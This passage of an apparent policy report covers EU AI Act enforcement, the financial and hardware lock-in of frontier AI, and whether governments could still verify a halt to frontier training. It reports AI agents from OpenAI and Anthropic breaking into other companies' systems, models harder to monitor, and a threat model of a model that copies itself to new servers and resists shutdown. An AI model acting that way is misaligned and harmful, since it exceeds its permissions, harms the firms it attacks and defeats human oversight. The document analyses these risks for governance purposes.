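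These errors can be corrected, because the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous. A developer can argue against this for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Both routes need staff to examine models one by one. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold within months.

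### Rules designed to change

The legislators knew the threshold would become outdated, so they allowed the Commission to change it by delegated act, a measure by which the Commission amends a specified detail of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. A draft from the negotiations, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already included both the threshold and this power.

By April 2026, twenty months after the Act entered into force, the Commission had not used its power to update the threshold. An internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and national governments had urged an update, and Bertuzzi reports that the Commission would not commit to one. Companies that have planned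 around a threshold have a reason to oppose changing it, and every change reduces the predictability that a fixed number was meant to provide.

The other main device is a code of practice. The Act states the duties of model makers in general terms, and the code explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies and campaigners. It came out in July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission can have a code revised without a new law, and in that respect the code has worked better than the delegated act.

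The code is easy to revise partly because it binds so little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that signs still has to show that it complies, whereas one that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. The code's wording also needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It analyses the text much as a court would analyse a statute and ends with a checklist.

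### The postponement

The rules for high-risk uses depended on technical standards that nobody had written. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. Without standards, a company had to guess what a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" required of its product. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years.

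The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses on 19 November 2025. Parliament insisted on fixed dates and voted 569 to 45 for its version the following March, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied. It postponed the duties for recruitment, credit and similar uses by 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months.

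It also corrected some early mistakes. Since February 2025 the Act had required every company using AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. That duty had been a heavy burden on small firms, so the new version requires only that companies take steps to support such understanding. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the old definition could have made ordinary convenience features high-risk. The legislators acknowledged that complying had cost more than expected.

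A high-risk product already on sale when the rules begin may stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design does not change, so each month of postponement increases the number of exempt products. This probably matters most for devices, since software rarely stays the same for long. The first of the missing standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

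The duties on models took effect on schedule in August 2025, two weeks after the Commission issued guidelines on how to comply (Reuters, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). A year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

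The powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other firms, and that lawyers were disputing how far the Act reached. One disputed point is whether it covers a model that its maker uses only internally, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

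In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Campaigners quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) want it to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns for strict rules, but the complaint is fair because a unit of 36 people can check few of those declarations.

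### Wrong categories or useful powers

The Centre for Future Generations says the Act risks being premature and tying institutions to a path that AI may not follow. It also expects the Act to be hard to amend. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were cosmetic and only bought time.

Early predictions about technology are often wrong. Writers in the 2000s and 2010s expected the internet to shut people into echo chambers, but the evidence has turned out much more mixed. After ChatGPT appeared, some commentators predicted that generated text and images would wreck democracy on their own, which did not happen in the 2024 elections. Both groups inferred social outcomes from features of the technology and paid too little attention to how people and institutions would respond.

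A more modest kind of foresight is to ask which hazards existing systems, or plausible extensions of them, would create in society as it is. Researchers did this for biased decision-making software, and their warnings are probably one reason it has done less damage than they feared. The Act's list of high-risk uses came from similar reasoning and has aged fairly well, because a biased recruitment tool is still a hazard. The Act's mistakes were to organise the rules for all AI around uses, and to fix dates for rules that relied on standards not yet written.

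The law has only partly entrenched its first categories. Legislators who reopened it in 2026 mostly changed dates and kept the structure, and the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents that as a merit. But no company has yet had to obey the rules for high-risk uses, and amending them took eight months, which is quick for a law critics expected to be hard to change.

The case for the Act rests on the office it created. When AI agents started breaking into companies' systems, that Office had legal authority over the agents' makers, although nobody had drafted the Act with such agents in mind. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Anthropic's chief executive was calling for in September 2026 had been EU law since August 2025. The amending law then extended the Office's authority from models to many of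 the products built on them and let it inspect premises.

For general-purpose models, this second view is stronger. The 2021 proposal did not cover them, but it gave legislators a bill they could add them to. For high-risk uses, the critics' case is stronger so far, because companies prepared for duties that were then postponed, and nobody has received the protection. Both conclusions are provisional until the Office has tested a company that refuses to cooperate.

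The closing date for a law is the last point at which legislators could take a different approach without making companies undo work they had done to comply.

| Date | Rules for particular uses | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | April 2021, the Commission's proposal | June 2023, Parliament's text |
| First warning | July 2025 at the latest, the companies' request for a pause | Autumn 2023, the objections of France, Germany and Italy; by April 2026, the calls to update the threshold |
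| Closing | Still open; likely to narrow from December 2027, when companies must comply | Still open; the Commission can change the threshold, and have the code revised, without a new law |
| Reversal | July 2026, a delay of 12 to 16 months that took eight months to pass and enlarged the stock of exempt products | None so far |

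## What ties frontier AI to its present course: scaling, chips and data centres

The companies that build general-purpose models may find it harder to change course than the EU's legislators do. By November 2026, one of these companies had signed contracts, mostly for computing power, that run to 2045.

Those contracts pay for a particular way of building AI. Developers use specialised chips in data centres to train very large neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. They improve the models mainly by scaling, or using more computation, and increasingly run them as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision.

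Critics of this course want different things. Some favour narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow and check. Others, including Amodei at Anthropic, would keep the technology but develop it more slowly.

### Why neural networks fit the chips

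Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, and each output is a sum that does not depend on the others. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to draw images for video games, can compute thousands of these sums at once. An ordinary processor computes them mostly one after another and loses time fetching numbers from memory.

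Researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1960s and a working image-recognition network by 1989, but few took the approach seriously until GPUs became available. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

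Neural networks then began to earn money, and chipmakers designed new chips around them. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and was profitable only if people used it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed for models already in commercial use, and ideas that needed other kinds of arithmetic ran slowly. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Few researchers persist with an idea that runs badly, so chipmakers see no demand for a chip that would suit it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, whereas most language models write one word at a time.

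Software, tests and skills also tie frontier AI to its present course. Most researchers write their models in a few free software libraries, which work best with the leading chips, and students learn those libraries first. Researchers also rank models on shared tests, where a new design looks like a failure until someone trains it at a scale close to the leaders'. Increasingly, only rich companies can afford to do that. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that a single model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects a newer dependence to form as AI agents take over the planning, writing and testing of software, because whoever controls the agents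 gains control over how everyone else's software develops.

None of this shows that neural networks were the wrong choice. Hooker concedes that nobody can observe how a neglected idea would have done on chips built for it, the same difficulty Cowan met with heavy-water reactors. Some evidence also suggests that the present design won on merit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used small training runs to compare transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older kind that reads text one word at a time. The two improved with scale at clearly different rates, which suggests that the transformer's advantage grows with size, although the largest network had only 29 million weights.

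Commercial choices shaped the models too. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as a system that earns $100 billion in profits. The term usually means AI that matches people at most tasks.

### Has research narrowed?

With the light-water reactor in mind as a warning, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted the AI papers in a large online archive into topics and measured how evenly the papers covered them. This variety rose quickly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017, even though the number of papers kept growing fast. Papers involving companies were less varied than the rest and concentrated on language, images and computing hardware, while universities did more on health and ethics. The difference in variety became less certain once the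 researchers allowed for how much each organisation published. Stanford, MIT and Berkeley were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft.

Their data end in August 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, cover later years with 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Language models featured in fewer than 340 papers a year up to 2022, or under 4% of that year's total, and in 3,720 papers in 2025, or 19%. But papers on everything else also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,000. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which compares the vocabulary of papers, finds that computer science began converging on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) well before 2022, and that this convergence has slowed slightly since 2021.

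So researchers' attention has become concentrated, but the other lines of work survive. Paper counts are a poor measure of funding, however, because an approach can have hundreds of papers without anyone having paid to try it at full scale.

### The money already promised

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, almost three times their 2024 total (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Much of that money pays for AI chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, reported in November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Alphabet has also promised $924 billion in future purchases.

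The four companies used to pay for such building comfortably out of their own income. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to autumn 2025 to $62 billion in the year to autumn 2026. They now borrow more and issue shares, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Debt constrains a company more than shares do, because the company owes interest in bad years as well as good ones.

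Lenders have also begun to finance the chips themselves. In June 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

Suppliers, investors and customers are often the same firms. According to the investment site inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years. If Anthropic cut back, Amazon would lose sales and some of the value of its stake in Anthropic.

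### What a commitment requires: Anthropic's payments

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing make it possible to estimate how much a company must earn to meet its purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the first November filing listed $895.4 billion of these commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total a week later at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

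Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. Suppose these payments can take up 60% of revenue, leaving the rest for staff, other costs and profit.

| Billions of dollars a year | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030, average |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due | 70.7 | 117 |
| Revenue needed, if payments take 60% of it | 118 | 195 |
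| Revenue needed, compared with the third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| Shortfall if revenue stays at 67.8 and other costs are 27 | 30 | 76 |

Anthropic could reach the first target quickly. Fortune reported that its revenue had grown about 47% in one quarter, and two more quarters like that would take revenue past $118 billion a year. But the company has to grow, whether or not its managers think growth is safe. If it held back new models and revenue stayed flat, the roughly $81 billion it raised in its 19 November share listing would cover the shortfall until about mid-2028, not counting any cash it already had.

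About a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either side can end the SpaceX contract, which costs $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice. Ending it would close about a fifth of the later shortfall. But Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion for computing that the total doesn't include.

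Anthropic could also rent unwanted capacity to other companies, but the renters would probably be its rivals, who would use the chips to train their own models. If every developer slowed down at once, few companies would want the capacity. The contracts do not require Anthropic to train anything in particular, and it could use the chips to serve customers with its existing models as long as those customers stayed.

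A public listing also exposes a company to investors' daily judgment. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, so shareholders would find it hard to force a faster pace through the courts. They can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Investors do not always reward speed, though. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results showed slower advertising growth and unchanged spending plans.

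### Growth, pensions, lobbying and rivalry

Governments also have reasons to keep the spending going. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the dependence, because the United States imports much of the equipment and imports are subtracted when calculating its output, but a sudden stop would still hurt the economy. Savers are exposed too, because seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, by the end of 2025. A pension fund that follows the index therefore has about a third of its American shares in them.

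The industry has also begun to spend on politics. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. The industry could easily afford many times more, since its four largest investors spend $100 million on capital in little more than an hour.

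National rivalry probably does more than campaign money to keep governments on AI's present course. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth treated slowness as a greater danger than imperfect models, and China's government is investing heavily in AI, partly for military ends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes American technology companies, banks and government agencies as a single system that officials regard as essential to national leadership. Jedlička doubts that this makes the path certain, because people organise against technologies that threaten them, and forecasts that consider only the forces pushing AI forward omit this conflict.

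### How firm the ties are

Developers have already changed their method once since the chips became standard. Until about 2024 they relied mainly on pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, and into letting it reason at length before it replies. The switch was quick because the new methods use the same chips, much as typewriter mechanics could change while the keyboard stayed the same. Khanbayov and Kurban find that research changes similarly fast, with topics such as language models and image generation going from marginal to dominant within one to three years.

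A change that used less computation would go against more interests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once forecast that high costs, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth of computation and force a partial change of approach, but the largest training runs have kept growing rapidly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a later essay in which Hooker argues that scaling is fading, partly because small recent models beat much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion. Both are transformers, so the comparison is better evidence that developers can get more from the current approach than that they are leaving it.

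The equipment wears out fairly fast. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. If the other three companies divide their spending in the same way, about $475 billion of what the four buy in 2026 will need replacing by about 2032. But the equipment and buildings wear out at different times, as railway wagons and track did, and each new chip has to work with the existing software and buildings.

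Data centres can serve many kinds of model, since they supply power and cooling, and their chips can run weather forecasts or protein models as readily as a chatbot. The power stations that supply them may be the longest-lasting tie to AI's present course. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues published estimates of the emissions from training language models and urged researchers to favour efficient methods. Since then, some utilities have reopened closed fossil-fuel plants or ordered new gas plants to serve data centres, according to Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026).

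Gui and Dai explain why cheaper clean power may not end AI's use of fossil fuel. In their model, a system of capability *x* needs computation in proportion to *x*^(1+α), so if α is 1, doubling capability takes four times the computation. As long as customers' willingness to pay rises at least as fast as the energy needed, the developer builds the most capable system it can and burns fossil fuel to cover any shortfall in clean power. Extra clean power then allows more AI without fully replacing the fossil fuel. The cost of power restrains the developer only when energy needs grow faster than customers' willingness to pay.

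A financial crash could reopen some of these choices. Companies would cancel unbuilt data centres, and chips would become cheap, as fibre-optic cable did after the telecoms crash of 2001. Universities and governments could then afford experiments that only large companies can pay for now. A crash would probably do less to change the kind of model people build, because the cheap chips would still suit neural networks best. American utilities had a similar pause in the 1970s and still kept to the light-water reactor.

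### What is still cheap to change

| Alternative | What it can reuse | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Chips, software, staff and buildings | Little to build, but a company that sold only these would give up the revenue its contracts assume |
| Interpretable designs based on matrix multiplication | The same | Little at small scale; perhaps $1 billion for a test at the size of a frontier model |
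| Interpretable designs that need other arithmetic | Buildings and power supply | A new chip, which takes two to three years, and new software |
| Slower release | Everything | No new equipment; lost customers for a company that slows down alone |

Narrow systems are the cheapest alternative to add, since any company or laboratory can build them alongside general models. They are also the hardest to use as a replacement for general models, and they would redirect frontier AI only if developers stopped building those models. Nobody knows how well interpretable designs would work at full scale, because almost all the money has gone to the leading design. Slower release requires no new technology, so how much a developer loses by it depends almost entirely on whether competitors slow down too.

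| Date | Kind of model | Scale of building | Pace of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commitment | July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI | The same investment | November 2022, the release of ChatGPT |
| First warning | 2019, Rudin's case for interpretable models | 2019, Strubell and colleagues on the emissions from training | March 2023, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
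| Closing | Still open for designs that run on today's chips; closed for a research group that needs a new kind of chip, unless a government or large company pays | Still open for contracts not yet signed; partly closed for Anthropic until 2030 and beyond | Still open for governments, or for the leading companies together; narrowing for any one company as its payments rise |
| Reversal | None; the shift towards reinforcement learning and long reasoning kept the same chips | None so far | None across the industry |

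## Whether governments could still halt or slow frontier training

A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, but governments could slow every company within their borders at once. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks how long they will keep that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and finds an acceptable risk of catastrophe in only one, where governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long time. Barnett makes the narrower claim that governments seeing no need for a halt today should make sure they could impose one later.

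### The regime that would have to work

Barnett asks whether governments could still set up a regime that prohibits any training run above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory to one of them. Monitoring equipment would check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Governments would also restrict research that weakens the ban, such as work on training capable models with less computation, and each country would let its rivals verify all this. People could keep using existing models.

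*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban's limit. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and roughly a thousandth of the largest training run of August 2026. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training outright, whereas the EU's threshold only triggers duties.

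Barnett focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Large training runs are the stage that outsiders can watch, as flight tests were for MIRVs. Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause mass harm itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

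### What would take the option away

Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make the regime harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could undo each.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tricks that defeat the monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| The training limit | | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or more computation for each answer |
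| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people |
| Political will | Lobbying by AI companies; countries refusing inspections; lack of deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in world politics | |

Barnett gives no method for this sorting, but everything in the last column is knowledge or a file, which nobody can recall once others have copied it. New leaders can reverse a political decision, but a reversible failure can still lead to an irreversible one. If a major power refused inspections for two years, its developers could train a dangerous model in that time.

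### How quickly better algorithms erode a limit

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation does not pause AI development by itself, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it with the same type of chip and the same length of run would take only 1,000 chips after about 4.2 years at the slow rate (log 100 ÷ log 3), or 1.1 years at the fast one (log 100 ÷ log 60).

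| Chips needed for the same model | Years at threefold a year | Years at sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 2.8 |

A government that left clusters of up to 1,000 chips unmonitored would have either about four years or about thirteen months before one of those clusters could train the model. It could then either lower the limit, which would mean inspecting many more owners, or restrict the research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

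The calculation depends most on the difference between the two rates, which the evidence does not settle. The Centre for Future Generations estimated about threefold for the same trend. The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI, and concerns how cheaply developers can match abilities that others have already reached. Some of that saving probably comes from learning from the leaders, so a halt at the frontier might slow it.

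### Chips that governments cannot find

Barnett's account of where AI chips are made and held is fairly reassuring. In mid-2026 a small number of factories made virtually all high-end AI chips, using key materials and machines from a handful of suppliers, and most of the world's AI computing power was in relatively few large data centres. Tracking new chips from the factory would be easier than finding chips already sold.

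The absolute number of chips outside those data centres is the worry. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that American prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $50,000, that would be 50,000 to 83,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run if somebody gathered them in one place. Chips also spread legally. Reuters reported that the United States cleared ten Chinese firms in May 2026 to buy Nvidia's H200.

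Barnett warns that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The spread of the chips themselves may be reversible, though, since Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. But better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful each year.

Developers would not need one big data centre if they could train a large model across many small clusters connected over the internet. Frontier companies keep publishing methods for this, and in 2026 a smaller group described training a language model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. The largest open models have far more weights, so this is weaker evidence that anyone could use the method at the frontier than that it works at all. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet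 providers to look for the traffic such training creates. Barnett warns that competent adversaries might be able to evade that search.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, limits on training no longer contain it. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because training creates many copies on different chips and saves earlier versions. The weights of the top models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem.

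Governments would then have to monitor how people use models, including on clusters of a few chips. If the developer had published the weights, or somebody had stolen them, such monitoring would be close to hopeless. Barnett's two examples of top open models, from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are both Chinese, and Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability in a closed American model could appear within a year in a model that anyone can download.

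Barnett's worst case is a model that can copy itself to new servers, obtain computing power and resist attempts to shut it down. Researchers at RAND have considered remedies as extreme as disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the global internet, but Barnett doubts even these would be enough.

### AI that does AI research

Automating AI research could close the window in several ways. A model that can do this research is dangerous by Barnett's definition, and it could find better algorithms while running on few chips. Limits on human researchers would also achieve little once software could do their work.

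OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its goal of an automated research intern. Figures that OpenAI added under the same title in November show that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

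By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although agents were automating some parts. Decrypt reported that about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Then, on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

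Some of this disagreement arises because OpenAI counted finished tasks, while Google measured the pace of progress. If agents instantly finished 46% of the work and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments also wait for chips and people have to check the agents' work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar gap, with Claude writing much of the company's code while senior staff still choose which problems are worth working on.

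On this evidence, AI had sped up parts of the research by late 2026 without taking it over. The window could still be closing, because Barnett's definition requires only that a model "substantially aid" the development of a harmful one. The agents of October 2026 may already do so for ordinary research tasks. If they do, the regime would have to cover existing models too.

### Would two rivals keep to a halt?

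Political support for at least the option of slowing down has grown inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which employees of the main Western laboratories asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts their number above 1,350. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

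Governments would also have to trust each other throughout the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts alone, that source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries pause, each may be tempted to restart in secret. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme would need less time to reach the frontier where the pause left it. The trailing country would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 after two years. The less time the other side has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. At about 6.9 months, that monitoring costs one of the countries more than the agreement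 is worth to it, and the pause no longer holds voluntarily.

| Conditions in Gan's example | Last month in which both would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

These figures come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. They show which terms matter, and that a pause that looks stable at signing can fail later even if neither government changes its mind. All of them fall short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China. The pressure in Gan's model would largely disappear if the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, but Barnett's regime tracks new chips without stopping their production.

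### The case against building it

Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Because governments could pass a point of no return without noticing, Barnett advises them to act early. A sceptic can object that this argument applies equally well in any year, because it doesn't depend on any sign that the window is about to close.

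Barnett's answer depends on the first steps having "relatively small costs". Those steps would be to track chips, keep their production in few places, develop monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to China. None of these stops anyone from training a model, and a government could abandon them later, whereas it could not recall a dangerous model. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct supports this reasoning. But Barnett gives no figures for the costs. Limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, as Barnett proposes, would lose manufacturers some business and push universities and small companies towards renting chips.

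Governments can also steer AI in many ways without such a regime. The EU can demand safety tests, courts can hold developers liable, and Congress can restrict military uses without counting the world's chips. Barnett accepts that the regime matters less to governments content with less assurance, but argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires verification. This seems right for a limit meant to hold for years. A shorter slowdown is possible without inspectors, for up to about a year in Gan's example. But Gan also finds that some domestic rules can raise the risk to the world while lowering it at home, because they delay the leader late in the process, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up.

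The regime would give governments considerable power. Barnett discusses regular interviews with AI researchers, inspectors stationed full-time at AI companies, chips that stop working unless they report their location, and, in extreme cases, military force against violators. A government could use the same tools against critics or commercial competitors. Steering buyers towards rented chips would also strengthen the few companies that own the large data centres. Finke notes that someone may spend money to keep an agreement in force even after safe development becomes possible, and that none of the eight sets of treaties in the study specifies when its purpose has been achieved.

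*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian lock-in among the dangers of uncontrolled AI, implying that having no regime could concentrate power too. That is a fair point, but it does not make the regime safe. Finke's remedy is a time limit, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing the cap. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. Some proposals would instead give each country keys to switch off the others' data centres. No single government would then control the halt, but each would gain power over the others' economies.

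A halt may also be the wrong aim. It would forgo medical and economic benefits, and OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help make AI safer and build defences against misuse. Barnett replies that keeping the option to halt does not commit anyone to using it, and that slowing or redirecting AI under strong verification would need largely the same equipment. Gan's pause allows safety research to continue, which makes the agreement last longer. Much of the disagreement over halting is about how much safety research can achieve without access to more capable models, which is uncertain.

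In late 2026 the physical conditions for a verified halt still existed, mainly because large training runs needed so many chips, but the necessary tools did not exist. Barnett describes chip monitoring as early work that would have to become robust enough to withstand attacks by governments.

| Date | Verified halt by the United States and China | Slowdown by one government |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | July 2019, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | The same |
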